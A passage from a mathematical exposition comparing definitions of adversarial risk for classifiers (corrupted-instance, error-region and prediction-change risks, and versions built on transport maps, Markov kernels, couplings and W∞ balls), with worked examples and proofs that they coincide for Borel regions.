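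For the third line, suppose c is constant on the ε-ball around x. Then c(x′) = c(x) for every allowed x′, so the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are the same. They can differ only if the ball contains a point whose true label differs from that of x, which happens with probability β.

Suppose some allowed perturbation x′ of x has a different true label, so c(x′) ≠ c(x). If the classifier h is right at both points, its prediction changes between them, and x counts toward prediction-change risk. If h is wrong at either point, x counts toward error-region risk. A classifier therefore can't have both low error-region risk and low prediction-change risk when many inputs are within the allowed perturbation of a point with a different true label.

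Either the corrupted-instance risk or the error-region risk can be the larger of the two, as the two columns of the table show. The prediction-change risk can be lower than the standard risk. For example, a constant classifier never changes its prediction, so its prediction-change risk is zero even if it misclassifies some inputs.

CI and ER agree when β = 0, that is, when c is constant on the ε-ball around almost every input. CI and PC agree exactly when almost every misclassified input lies within ε of a point where h predicts the other label. Diochnos and colleagues state stronger conditions for PC to match ER. They require that h is right on the unperturbed inputs ("initial correctness") and that small perturbations preserve the true label ("truth proximity").

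The three definitions can agree even when the classifier gets some unperturbed inputs wrong. If we remove the inputs between −0.2 and 0.2 from the example, so that x is uniform on the remaining length of 1.6, perturbations can change the true label only on a set of inputs with probability zero. The classifier is still wrong on [0.2,0.3), so its standard risk is 0.0625. All three definitions count the inputs in [0.2,0.5) and give an adversarial risk of 0.1875.

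Whether real data satisfy β = 0 depends on the perturbation budget. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) reproduce MNIST and CIFAR-10 images whose true label changes under small perturbations. One example uses an ℓ2 budget of 6, far above the 0.4 to 0.8 typical for CIFAR. They also cite a user study suggesting that β = 0 fails on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, which is also larger than usual. They leave open whether β = 0 holds at the budgets researchers normally use.

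### Stability against fidelity to the truth

When β is not zero, the definitions can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. For example, suppose 90% of the inputs are at −0.1 and 10% are at 0.1, with c = 1{x ≥ 0} and ε = 0.2 as before. The adversary can then move an input from either point to the other. The perfect classifier h = c has corrupted-instance risk 1 and error-region risk 0. The classifier that always answers 0 has corrupted-instance risk 0.1 and error-region risk 1, because the adversary can move every input to 0.1, where the true label is 1.

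Both papers prefer the error-region form. Gourdeau and colleagues object that the corrupted-instance form penalises even the true function. Their extreme example is a parity function, whose value on a string of bits depends on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is even or odd. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the value, so the true function has corrupted-instance risk 1 when the adversary can change a single bit. On a bounded space, any classifier with zero corrupted-instance risk would also have to be constant if the perturbation budget were large enough.

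Part of the case for the corrupted-instance form is that evaluating it at x requires only the label of x and the classifier. The error-region form also requires the true labels of all nearby points, labels that no training set contains in full. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that adopts the exact-in-the-ball form, notes that this form has received much less study. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three risks but works mainly with the corrupted-instance one, for the same reason.

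Diochnos and colleagues reply that the choice of definition shouldn't depend on how hard it is to compute. One can define robustness by the error region and use the other risks as approximations where the true labels are unknown. This works if small perturbations preserve the true label, but in the two-point example the approximation would select the wrong classifier.

The corrupted-instance form is also justified in principle when the task is to recover the original object's label from a damaged record of it. If noise on a camera makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign, the car should still stop. The error-region form suits cases where the adversary changes the object itself, so that the correct label changes with it.

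### What happens to the theorems

Both papers prove their main results for strings of n bits, where the adversary can change up to r bits. The number of differing bits is the square of the ℓ2 distance between two strings, so the adversary has an ℓ2 budget of √r but can only move to other bit strings.

Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions on monotone conjunctions, functions that answer 1 when every bit on some list is 1. Let |h| and |c| be the lengths of the lists for the classifier and the truth. The robustness of h is the mean number of bits that the adversary must change to succeed. For uniformly random inputs they prove that

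- prediction-change robustness equals |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|);
- corrupted-instance robustness lies between |h|/4 and |h| + ½;
- error-region robustness lies between min(|h|,|c|)/16 and min(|h|,|c|) + 1 if h ≠ c, and is infinite if h = c.

A hypothesis h with a long list therefore looks robust under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change measures even when c has a short list. This difference appeared in experiments with 100 bits and 7,232 training examples. The experiments used FIND-S, an algorithm that starts with all the bits on its list and removes any bit that is 0 in an example with label 1. When c had 20 or more bits on its list, examples with label 1 were so rare that FIND-S almost always kept all 100 bits, yet its average error was below 0.0001. Its corrupted-instance and prediction-change robustness was about 50 bits, but its error-region robustness was only about |c|/2, or 10 bits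 for a 20-bit target.

The adversary must set all 100 bits to 1 to make this h output 1, and on average half of them already are. To cause an error, it only has to set the bits in c to 1, because c then outputs 1 while h still outputs 0. The three measures were close for a second algorithm, whose lists were never longer than the target's.

The same paper also proves a lower bound on the error-region risk of every classifier. The error set has probability R. For uniform n-bit inputs, a ball around one string expands least among sets of the same probability. If R = 0.01 and n is large, changing about 1.17√n bits raises the error-region risk to at least 0.5, and changing about 2.34√n bits raises it to at least 0.99.

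This bound is false for the other two risks. Let the true label be 1 with probability 0.01, and let h always output 0. Then the standard risk is 0.01, and for every budget the corrupted-instance risk stays at 0.01 and the prediction-change risk stays at 0. A similar bound does hold if h outputs each label on at least 1% of the inputs. Expanding both decision regions by 2.34√n bits then makes them overlap on at least about 99% of the inputs, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance risks are both at least about 0.99.

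Gourdeau and colleagues ask when a learner can reach low adversarial risk with a number of labelled examples that grows at most polynomially with n. They prove that, under the error-region definition, a class of functions allows this for every input distribution only if it has at most two functions and these differ on every input. This holds even if the adversary can change only one bit.

For example, suppose the first two bits of every input are equal, and the true labeling function either always returns the first bit or always returns the second. These two functions agree on every sample, so data cannot distinguish them. They disagree once the adversary flips one of the two bits, so h's label is then wrong under one of them. The error-region risks of h against the two functions therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of the risks is ½ or more.

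The corrupted-instance risk is also at least ½ here, but for a different reason. One flip can turn a string that starts with 00 and a string that starts with 11 into the same string starting with 01. Any label h gives that string is wrong for one of the two inputs, even if the learner knows the ground truth. The failure comes from the overlap between the balls around the inputs, whereas the error-region failure comes from missing information.

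Under the error-region definition, monotone conjunctions are learnable against an adversary who can change on the order of log n bits, for the uniform distribution and others without sharp jumps in probability between neighbouring strings. Beyond that order, learning fails even for the uniform distribution. The positive result does not hold under the corrupted-instance definition. If the true label is the first bit, each string can be paired with the one that differs only in that bit. The two strings have different labels and the adversary can change either into the other, so at least one counts as an error for any h. Under the uniform distribution, the risk is therefore at least ½ at a budget of one bit, however much data the learner has.

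Gourdeau and her co-authors also prove a computational theorem that holds under both definitions. They take a function that is hard to learn, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as a last bit. The new labeling function applies the original function to the majority vote of each block. An ordinary learner can copy the last bit, but a robust learner has to solve the original hard problem because the adversary may flip that bit. Changing k bits never overturns a majority vote on these inputs, so β = 0, the condition under which the two risks are equal.

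### The proposal to exclude moves that change the label

Suggala and colleagues agree that the corrupted-instance form penalises correct behaviour, but they restrict the adversary instead of changing the target label. They choose a base classifier g, such as human vision, and call a move from x to x′ adversarial only if h(x) = g(x) = g(x′) and h(x′) ≠ g(x). Their adversarial risk S is the probability that such a move exists. S excludes ordinary errors, so R + S is the quantity to compare with the other risks.

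When g = c, every error included in R + S is also an error under both the corrupted-instance (CI) and error-region (ER) forms, so R + S ≤ min(CI, ER). In the worked example, S is the probability of [0.3,0.5), which is 0.10, and R + S = 0.25. When h = c, R + S = 0.

They use this definition to dispute claims that accuracy and robustness must conflict. If g is a Bayes-optimal classifier, every minimiser of R + λS over all measurable classifiers is also Bayes-optimal, for any weight λ ≥ 0. Under 0-1 loss, this follows because g minimises R and has S = 0, the smallest possible value, so any other minimiser of the sum must have the same standard risk. The argument depends heavily on using g both as the standard of accuracy and to determine which perturbations count, and the trade-off returns if g is not Bayes-optimal.

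They also show that the older, corrupted-instance form avoids a trade-off if some Bayes-optimal rule is constant on the ε-ball around almost every input, which they call the margin condition. If no such rule exists, every minimiser loses standard accuracy when the weight on the additional errors CI − R is large enough.

The worked example has β = 0.20, which violates the condition. Every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has CI = 0.20. No classifier has a lower CI, because the adversary can move x and x + 0.4 to the same point for each x in [−0.4,0). At threshold 0, R + λ(CI − R) equals 0.2λ. Threshold 0.2 has standard risk 0.10, so its total is 0.1 + 0.1λ, which is smaller for every λ > 1.

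At λ = 1 these thresholds have the same corrupted-instance risk, although their standard risks range from 0 to 0.10. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives other examples, and suggests that choosing carefully among the minimisers could reduce the trade-off. A careful choice can't always remove the trade-off, because in the two-point example every classifier with zero standard risk has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, compared with 0.1 for the constant classifier.

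Diochnos and colleagues reply that the proposal is a hybrid of the corrupted-instance and error-region forms. They call it "strong adversarial risk", because the answer at x′ must differ from both the original label of x and the true label of x′, and do not analyse it further. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) uses a loss of this restricted kind alongside a true-label loss, and proves one of its guarantees for both.

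For a Gaussian mixture with means ±w*, Suggala and his co-authors construct a linear classifier whose standard risk is within 0.02 of optimal but whose adversarial risk S is at least 0.95, so they do not conclude that ordinary training is enough. The classifier gives tiny weights to many irrelevant coordinates, and an ℓ∞ adversary can change its output by shifting all of those coordinates slightly. The ℓ2 length of that shift is 2‖w*‖², which exceeds the distance between the two means when ‖w*‖ > 1, so the example does not show the same weakness for small ℓ2 budgets.

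### Noisy labels

In many problems no function c exists, because the same input can occur with either label. In the Gaussian example, this is true of every input, since both densities are positive everywhere. The corrupted-instance risk needs no change, because the expansion formula already uses the label that comes with each input. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines the risk the same way, for an adversary who knows that label. Pydi and Jog also restrict their comparison to the corrupted-instance family.

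The prediction-change risk uses no labels. In the Gaussian example it is the probability that a point lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is Φ(1.5) − Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.242. The corrupted-instance risk is 0.309.

The error-region risk requires a correct label at x′, which the data do not provide. One fix is to treat the Bayes-optimal rule's label as correct. The Gaussian classifier A = [0,∞) is the Bayes-optimal rule, so its error-region risk becomes 0 for every budget. But it mislabels 15.9% of inputs without any adversary, so even the inequality R ≤ ER fails.

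Another fix is to draw a new label at x′ after the perturbation, using the class probabilities there. The adversary then does best by pushing inputs towards 0, where both labels are equally likely, and numerical integration gives a risk of about 0.266. But every classifier is wrong half the time at 0, so this risk reflects both the classifier's weaknesses and the ambiguity of the labels at the points the adversary can reach.

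## Risk by deterministic transport maps

The expansion formula measures how many inputs the adversary can turn into errors, but it does not record where those inputs go. A transport map f does, because it gives each input x one new position f(x). Pinot and colleagues build their definition on such maps. Their adversary picks two measurable maps, f₀ for inputs with label 0 and f₁ for inputs with label 1, and the perturbed inputs then follow the push-forward distributions f₀♯p₀ and f₁♯p₁. In the notation used so far, the risk of a region A is

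R_map(A) = sup over f₀, f₁ of [T·f₀♯p₀(A) + f₁♯p₁(Aᶜ)] / (T+1),

where neither map may move inputs by more than ε. Here f₀♯p₀(A) is the probability that f₀ moves a label-0 input into A. The correct label is still that of the original input.

With one map per label, the adversary can maximise the two terms separately. An adversary who did not know the labels would need a single map for both. In the Gaussian example (A = [0,∞), ε = 0.5), it could control the classifier's answer only for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and its best strategy would be to make the answer wrong for the more likely label at each one. By symmetry, its risk would be [Φ(1) − Φ(0.5)] + Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.217, compared with 0.309 for an adversary who knows the labels.

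### A budget for every input or for almost every input

The limit ε can apply to every x or only to almost every x. Pinot et al. limit the essential supremum of ‖f(x) − x‖₂, the smallest bound that holds outside a null set, but do not specify which measure determines the null sets.

The limit must hold p₀-almost everywhere for f₀ and p₁-almost everywhere for f₁. Allowing exceptions on any set of zero volume would be a poor choice when the data have point masses. Suppose every label-0 input is at 0 and A = [3,∞). A map that sends 0 to 3 and keeps all other points fixed breaks the limit only at 0, which has zero volume, so the adversary could use it at any budget to make every label-0 input an error. Pydi and Jog use the almost-everywhere version for general losses, but when they restate the definition for the 0-1 loss, they require the limit to hold at every point.

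The risk is the same whether the maps must respect the perturbation limit everywhere or only outside a set of probability zero. Suppose f₀ exceeds the limit only on a set N with p₀(N) = 0. Let g₀ keep the points of N fixed and agree with f₀ everywhere else. Then g₀ is measurable and respects the limit everywhere. It also has the same push-forward of p₀ as f₀, because the two maps differ only on N. The same argument applies to f₁.

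Pinot and colleagues carried out a similar repair in their experiments on CIFAR10. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation but has no fixed limit, and kept the original image whenever the ℓ2 shift exceeded ε. This can reduce the number of errors, because the attack may exceed the limit on many images. The result is still a valid map on the test images, and every valid map gives a lower bound on the map risk. An adversarially trained network classified 83% of the original images correctly, but only 60%, 47% and 35% under this attack at ε = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Its map risk on those images was therefore at least 0.40, 0.53 and 0.65. (CIFAR10 has ten classes, so the adversary has ten maps instead of two.)

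### The worst maps for the Gaussian classifier

For the Gaussian classifier, one can write down a pair of worst maps. A label-0 input becomes an error when it lands in [0,∞), so let

f₀(x) = 0 if −0.5 ≤ x < 0, and f₀(x) = x otherwise.

No input moves further than 0.5, and f₀⁻¹(A) = [−0.5,∞).

A label-1 input has to land strictly below 0, because 0 itself belongs to A. There is no largest negative number, so the adversary has no nearest target to aim for and needs another rule. One choice is

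f₁(x) = (x − 0.5)/2 if 0 ≤ x < 0.5, and f₁(x) = x otherwise.

The new position is halfway between 0 and x − 0.5, the lowest point within reach. When x < 0.5, the new position is negative and the move has length (x + 0.5)/2, which is less than 0.5. For example, an input at 0.4 moves to −0.05. At x = 0.5 the formula would give 0, which still has the label 1. No other rule would do better, since the adversary cannot move an input from 0.5 to below 0. Hence f₁⁻¹(Aᶜ) = (−∞,0.5).

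Both sets have probability Φ(−0.5) under their own class, so these maps give a risk of 0.309, the same as the expansion formula.

Other maps do equally well against A. Pinot et al. study adversaries with and without a penalty for moving inputs. They illustrate the unpenalised case with two Gaussians, which the adversary shifts towards the boundary by the full budget. Here, the same shift is given by f₀(x) = x + 0.5 and f₁(x) = x − 0.5. The perturbed classes are N(−0.5,1) and N(0.5,1), and A again has an error of Φ(−0.5).

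The two attacks have different effects on other classifiers. After the full shifts, no region has an error below 0.309. After the hand-built maps, the region [−0.5,0) ∪ [0.5,∞) has an error of Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.067, lower than the Bayes risk of the original data. The region's adversarial risk is 0.5, its error under the best maps against it, because the supremum is taken separately for each region.

### Choosing the targets measurably

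No pair of maps that move every point by at most ε can give a risk above the expansion value. If f₀(x) lies in A, then x is within ε of a point of A, so x belongs to A⊕ε. Therefore f₀⁻¹(A) ⊆ A⊕ε, and the same argument gives f₁⁻¹(Aᶜ) ⊆ Aᶜ⊕ε.

To reach the value, the adversary needs a map that sends every point of A⊕ε into A. Each such point has at least one target in A within ε, but choosing the targets arbitrarily may produce a non-measurable function, which the definition excludes. Such a function would still send exactly the points of A⊕ε into A, and this set has a well-defined probability for Borel A. However, the probability of landing in some other Borel set could be undefined, in which case the perturbed inputs would have no distribution.

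Simple rules are enough for open and closed regions when ε > 0:

- If A is open, list a sequence of points a₁, a₂, … that is dense in A, and send x to the first one within ε. There always is one, because every point of A⊕ε has a point of A strictly closer than ε.
- If A is closed, the points of A within ε of x form a compact set. Send x to the one with the smallest first coordinate, and settle ties by the second coordinate, then the third, and so on. The inputs whose target has first coordinate at most t form the closed set (A ∩ {a : first coordinate ≤ t})⊕ε, so the target's first coordinate is a Borel function of x. Similar comparisons handle the others.

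Both rules give Borel maps. The rules cover all the classifiers in the original definition because the sign of a continuous function divides the space into one open and one closed region.

Neither rule works for every Borel region, as Pydi and Jog's half-cylinder region A shows. This region is formed by bending a flat Borel set S around an axis. From an axis point (t,0,0), the adversary can reach only the points of A that come from points (t,x₂) of S, all exactly ε away. A dense sequence may contain none of these points, and there may be no smallest x₂ among them. The adversary has to choose, for each t, one x₂ such that (t,x₂) is in S.

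Pydi and Jog obtain the map from Proposition 7.50 in Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve's monograph on stochastic optimal control. They apply the proposition to the function F(x,x′) = −1{x′ ∈ A} on the pairs with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε. The infimum of F over x′ is −1 if x is in A⊕ε, and 0 otherwise. For any δ > 0, the proposition gives a universally measurable map φ that moves no point by more than ε and keeps F(x,φ(x)) within δ of the infimum.

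Take δ = ½. Both F(x,φ(x)) and the infimum can only be −1 or 0, so if they differ by less than ½, they are equal. The near-optimal choice is therefore exactly optimal, and φ⁻¹(A) = A⊕ε. (A loss with more than two values may leave a gap that shrinks with δ but never closes.)

The proposition rests on the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem, which chooses targets by a kind of dictionary order:

1. The pairs (x,a) with a in A and ‖x − a‖₂ ≤ ε form a Borel set. If it is not empty, there is a continuous function g that maps the infinite sequences of natural numbers onto it.
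2. For a fixed x in A⊕ε, the sequences s for which g(s) has first component x form a non-empty closed set. Such a set has a first member in dictionary order. Call it s(x), and let φ(x) be the second component of g(s(x)).
3. Let t be any sequence. The inputs x for which s(x) comes before t are the first components of g(s) for all s before t. Those sequences s form an open set, so the inputs form an analytic set, which is universally measurable.
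4. Sets of this kind determine s(x), so s(x) and φ(x) are universally measurable functions of x. Outside A⊕ε, let φ(x) = x.

Using φ for f₀ and a similar map for f₁ and Aᶜ gives

R_map(A) = [T·p₀(A⊕ε) + p₁((Aᶜ)⊕ε)] / (T+1) = R_ε(A)

for every Borel region A, and the adversary attains the supremum.

The risk defined by transport maps equals the Minkowski version of the risk, even where the open and closed versions differ from it. In the earlier example, where every label-0 input is at 0 and ε = 0.5, a map can send 0 to 0.5, which is an error for A = [0.5,∞) but not for A = (0.5,∞).

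### From a universally measurable map to a Borel map

Pydi and Jog call the map in their lemma simply "measurable", but it cannot always be Borel. If φ were a Borel map with φ⁻¹(A) = A⊕ε, then A⊕ε would be a Borel set, which is false for the half-cylinder region.

This does not affect the risk, because p₀ is fixed and the adversary can ignore a set of probability zero. Let B₁, B₂, … be the open balls with rational centres and rational radii, which together generate all Borel sets. Since φ is universally measurable, each φ⁻¹(Bₖ) agrees with some Borel set Cₖ outside a Borel set Nₖ with p₀(Nₖ) = 0. The union N of all the Nₖ also has probability zero. Define a new map that keeps the points of N fixed and agrees with φ elsewhere. The inputs that it sends into Bₖ are

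(Cₖ outside N) ∪ (Bₖ ∩ N),

which is a Borel set, so the new map is Borel. It respects the budget everywhere and sends the same share of label-0 inputs into A as φ does. It may miss some points of A⊕ε, and which points it misses depends on p₀. The map for label 1 needs its own null set, chosen for p₁.

Control theory has the same trade-off, where a policy assigns an action to each state just as a map assigns a target to each input. *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control* (Shreve and Bertsekas, 1978) contrasts two classes of policy. Borel policies can be optimal or nearly optimal outside a set of starting states that has probability zero under a given distribution p, while universally measurable policies can be so at every state, regardless of p.

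### Why splitting a point mass does not help

A map, unlike a Markov kernel, can't split a point mass. This restricts the adversary on any finite data set, because each example is a point mass.

Against a fixed classifier, an adversary restricted to deterministic maps can achieve the same risk as one that randomises. Suppose the adversary moves an input x with label 0 to a random position within ε, and let q be the probability that the new position lies in A, where the classifier makes an error. If x is outside A⊕ε, q is always 0. If x is inside A⊕ε, the adversary can make q equal to 1 by always moving x to the same point of A. Randomising over several points of A can also give q = 1, but no more. Randomising can matter when the adversary has to commit to its attack before the defender chooses a classifier.

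For the same reason, attack software can return just one perturbed image per test image. If the search were exact, choosing randomly among several images would not find more errors in a fixed classifier.

### Lebesgue measurable regions

Pydi and Jog use a different method for Lebesgue measurable regions, which does not produce a map. The set function v(A) = p₀(A⊕ε) is submodular, like the nonlocal perimeter, and continuous along increasing sequences of sets and decreasing sequences of closed sets. These properties make v a 2-alternating capacity. A lemma of Huber and Strassen then gives, for a chosen A, a distribution ν with ν(A) = v(A) and ν(B) ≤ v(B) for every other set B. The inequalities imply W∞(p₀,ν) ≤ ε, so ν is a possible distribution of perturbed inputs, and ν(A) equals the expansion value p₀(A⊕ε).

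The lemma provides ν but no rule for moving each input, and such a rule may not exist. For example, let p₀ put all its mass at 0, with ε = 0.5 and A = (−∞,−0.5] ∪ [0.5,∞). The distribution ν with mass ½ at −0.5 and ½ at 0.5 satisfies all the conditions, since ν(A) = v(A) = 1 and any B that contains either point has v(B) = 1. But no map turns p₀ into ν. A map that sends 0 to 0.5 would also move all the mass into A, but the capacity argument does not single out that solution. Pydi and Jog acknowledge that, for this reason, their theorem for Lebesgue measurable regions does not cover maps, and Pydi repeats this in his dissertation.

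Their summary tables nevertheless include the map risk among the definitions that agree for Lebesgue measurable A when p₀ and p₁ have densities. The dense-sequence rule provides the missing map for ε > 0. It takes points a₁, a₂, … dense in A, sends x to the first one strictly closer than ε, and keeps x fixed if there is none. This Borel map sends the whole open expansion of A into A. The rest of A⊕ε has volume zero by the porosity argument, and therefore probability zero under p₀. The rule works for any set A. For the Gaussian classifier that also labels all negative rationals 1, it can send every label-0 input to a rational number, which gives the risk of 0.654 found earlier.

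If a region is not Borel, its probability after transport may be undefined for some maps, and the supremum must leave out those maps. For example, in the plane, let f₀ send each point (x₁,x₂) with |x₂| ≤ ε to (x₁,0) and keep the others fixed. Let A = N×{0}, where N is a subset of the line that is not Lebesgue measurable. A is Lebesgue measurable because it has area zero, but f₀⁻¹(A) = N×[−ε,ε] is not, so f₀♯p₀(A) is undefined if p₀ has a positive density.

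Without densities, even this restricted supremum can be too small. In the earlier example where p₀(A⊕ε) is undefined, p₀ is uniform on the segment {0}×[0,1] and A = {ε}×N, where N is a non-measurable subset of [0,1]. Only inputs in {0}×N can reach A, so if f₀♯p₀(A) exists, it is at most the largest length of a Borel subset of N. That length can be 0 even when the closed expansion of A has probability 1.

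## Risk by Markov kernels and couplings

A transport map sends all the mass at x to one place. Pydi and Jog dropped this restriction in 2019 by giving the adversary two Markov kernels, κ₀ for inputs with label 0 and κ₁ for inputs with label 1. The adversary observes an input x and its label y, then draws the new position x′ at random from κ_y(x,·). The risk of a region A is

R_ker(A) = sup over κ₀, κ₁ of [T·∫ κ₀(x,A) dp₀(x) + ∫ κ₁(x,Aᶜ) dp₁(x)] / (T+1),

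where κ₀(x,A) is the chance that a label-0 input at x lands in A.

The budget is a hard constraint, so for each label y, the essential supremum of ‖x′ − x‖₂ under the joint distribution of x and x′ must not exceed ε. Equivalently, κ_y(x,·) must put all its mass on the closed ε-ball around x for p_y-almost every x. The two conditions are equivalent because the probability of a move longer than ε is the mean, over x, of the mass that κ_y(x,·) puts outside the ball, and a non-negative function with mean zero is zero almost everywhere.

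Random noise is one example of a kernel. In the Gaussian example (A = [0,∞), ε = 0.5), suppose the adversary moves each input 0.5 to the left or right with equal probability. A label-0 input then lands in A with probability ½Φ(−0.5) + ½Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.188, and by symmetry this is the overall error. It is higher than the standard risk of 0.159 but well below the 0.309 that the best maps achieve. Those maps are also kernels, so R_ker(A) is at least 0.309.

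Kernels also avoid the measurability problem of the usual formula. In R_ker the supremum is outside the mean, and κ₀(x,A) is measurable in x by the definition of a kernel, so each strategy has a well-defined error rate for Borel A. It is less obvious that R_ker equals the expansion risk R_ε. Meunier and colleagues remarked in 2021 that Pydi and Jog had left this open, and used couplings to settle it for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses.

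### Couplings of labelled examples

Let P be the distribution of labelled examples (x,y). The adversary of Meunier and colleagues chooses a joint distribution γ of pairs (x,y) and (x′,y′) in which (x,y) follows P and, almost surely,

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε and y′ = y.

Each such γ determines a distribution Q of the perturbed examples (x′,y′), and the coupling risk R_coup(A) is the supremum over γ of the classifier's error under Q. The original definition allows any number of classes and metrics other than ℓ2.

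Without the condition y′ = y, an adversary could leave every input in place and change its label to the one the classifier did not choose, so every classifier would have risk 1.

Meunier and colleagues also express the constraint as a transport cost. Moving (x,y) to (x′,y′) has cost 0 if both conditions hold and infinite cost otherwise. Any coupling with finite mean cost therefore satisfies both conditions almost surely and has mean cost 0. This makes the set of distributions within transport cost η of P the same for every finite η ≥ 0. The budget ε enters through the cost function instead.

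Couplings can produce more distributions than maps because a map can't split a point mass. If all label-0 inputs are at 0 on the line, maps yield only the point masses in [−ε,ε], which don't form a convex set, whereas couplings yield the convex set of all distributions on that interval.

The difference between maps and kernels can remain when p₀ has no point masses. In the plane, let p₀ be uniform on the segment {0}×[0,1], and let p₀′ spread half its mass uniformly over {−ε}×[0,1] and half over {ε}×[0,1]. The only points of the two new segments within distance ε of (0,t) are (−ε,t) and (ε,t). A kernel can send (0,t) to each with probability 1/2, which produces p₀′. A map has to send some set S of heights to the right and the rest to the left, so the right-hand segment receives full density on S and none elsewhere, instead of half density everywhere.

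### A hard budget as a W∞ ball

The adversary can also choose the perturbed class distributions directly, without specifying any moves. Define

R_W∞(A) = sup of [T·p₀′(A) + p₁′(Aᶜ)] / (T+1),

where the supremum is over all p₀′ and p₁′ with W∞(p₀,p₀′) ≤ ε and W∞(p₁,p₁′) ≤ ε. This is the same adversary as the coupling adversary. A coupling can produce Q exactly when Q has the same label probabilities as P and each of its class distributions lies in the W∞ ball of radius ε around the original one.

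In one direction, suppose γ produces Q. Since γ keeps every label, it does not change the label probabilities. Conditioning γ on y = 0 gives a coupling of p₀ and p₀′ that moves points by at most ε almost surely, so W∞(p₀,p₀′) ≤ ε. The same holds for label 1.

The other direction needs a limit, because W∞ is an infimum. If W∞(p₀,p₀′) ≤ ε, the definition guarantees only that for each n there is a coupling πₙ that moves almost no mass further than ε + 1/n. Pydi and Jog obtain a coupling that respects ε itself as follows:

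1. All the πₙ have the same marginals, so for any δ > 0 a single compact set holds at least 1 − δ of the mass of every πₙ. By Prokhorov's theorem, a subsequence then converges weakly to some distribution π*, which is again a coupling of p₀ and p₀′.
2. Fix m. The pairs at distance at most ε + 1/m form a closed set, and πₙ gives this set probability 1 for every n ≥ m. The probability of a closed set cannot drop in a weak limit, so π* also gives it probability 1.
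3. This is true for every m, so π* moves almost no mass further than ε.

Doing the same for label 1 and mixing the two couplings in the proportions T:1 gives γ.

Pydi and Jog also describe a distribution-perturbing adversary who draws x′ from p_y′ independently of x given the label. Such a draw can land much farther from x than the budget allows. In the Gaussian example, p₀′ = N(−0.5,1) is at W∞ distance 0.5 from p₀, but an independent draw from p₀′ is more than 0.5 away from x about 74% of the time. The risk is still the same as under a pairing of x with x′ that stays within the budget, because the error rate depends only on the distribution of (x′,y). The W∞ condition guarantees that such a pairing exists.

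### From a coupling to a kernel

A distribution p followed by a kernel κ gives a coupling: draw x from p, then x′ from κ(x,·). Conversely, every coupling π with first marginal p has this form. That is, there is a kernel κ such that

π(B×C) = ∫ over B of κ(x,C) dp(x) for all Borel sets B and C.

Probabilists call this the disintegration of π. If p sits on finitely many points, κ is just the conditional probability κ(x,C) = π({x}×C)/p({x}). In general a single x has probability zero and the division is impossible, so the proof divides measures instead. On the line it runs as follows:

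1. For a rational number t, the measure B ↦ π(B×(−∞,t]) is never larger than p. By the Radon–Nikodym theorem it has a density H(x,t) with respect to p, which is unique up to a p-null set.
2. For almost every x, H(x,t) increases with t over the rationals, is continuous from the right, and has limits 0 and 1 at the two ends. These are countably many conditions, each of which fails only on a p-null set, so they all hold outside one null set N.
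3. Outside N, H(x,·) therefore extends to the distribution function of a probability distribution κ(x,·). On N, let κ(x,·) put all its mass at x.
4. The required formula holds when C is a half-line with a rational endpoint. The sets C for which it holds, with κ(x,C) measurable in x, are closed under complements and countable disjoint unions. They therefore include every Borel set.

There is a Borel bijection from ℝᵈ to ℝ whose inverse is also Borel, so the result carries over to every dimension. Pydi and Jog cite a general theorem for this step.

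If π moves no mass further than ε, then κ(x,·) puts all its mass on the closed ε-ball around x for p-almost every x. At the remaining points, the adversary can keep x fixed, so that κ satisfies the budget everywhere and π doesn't change.

Kernels, couplings and W∞ balls therefore allow exactly the same distributions of (x′,y). The expected loss depends only on this distribution, so the three risks are equal for any loss whose expectation exists under all of these distributions, such as a non-negative Borel loss. Pydi and Jog state their theorem for non-negative "ρ-measurable" losses, where ρ is the data distribution. This condition is too weak if it includes losses that are measurable only after ignoring ρ-null sets, because the adversary can move inputs onto such a set. In the previous section's example, a region on the horizontal axis has zero area, but its probability becomes undefined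 when a map moves inputs onto the axis.

The 2022 comparison is more cautious at first. There Pydi and Jog note only that

R_map ≤ R_ker ≤ R_W∞

follows from the definitions, and they prove equality after assuming that the loss is upper semicontinuous in x for each label. *Nonasymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models*, by Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2024), also uses smoothness conditions to equate adversarial risk with the risk under a distributional attack. The second inequality needs no such condition, since disintegration already makes it an equality.

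Requiring the loss to be upper semicontinuous also rules out every nonconstant classifier under the ordinary 0-1 loss. For label 0 the loss is 1{x ∈ A}, which is upper semicontinuous only if A is closed, and for label 1 it is 1{x ∈ Aᶜ}, which requires Aᶜ to be closed as well. Both are closed only if A is empty or all of ℝᵈ. Meunier and colleagues avoid this by counting a point on the boundary as an error for both labels. Pydi and Jog's summary of equivalences for the 0-1 loss leaves out the kernel risk, although it can be added without any continuity condition.

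### Closing the chain for the 0-1 loss

The missing step is an upper bound on what a distribution in a W∞ ball can do. Suppose W∞(p,p′) ≤ ε, and let π be a coupling of p and p′ that moves almost no mass further than ε. If x′ lies in A and x is within ε of x′, then x lies in A⊕ε. Hence

p′(A) = π(x′ ∈ A) ≤ π(x ∈ A⊕ε) = p(A⊕ε).

Applying this to p₀ with A and to p₁ with Aᶜ gives R_W∞(A) ≤ R_ε(A).

For every Borel region A, the definitions now form a closed chain:

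R_ε(A) ≤ R_map(A) ≤ R_ker(A) = R_coup(A) = R_W∞(A) ≤ R_ε(A).

The first and last terms are the same number, so all the risks are equal. In the Gaussian example each is 0.309.

| Link | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| R_ε ≤ R_map | Some measurable map sends A⊕ε into A | A is Borel |
| R_map ≤ R_ker | A map f is the kernel that puts all its mass at f(x) | f is Borel, if necessary after a change on a null set |
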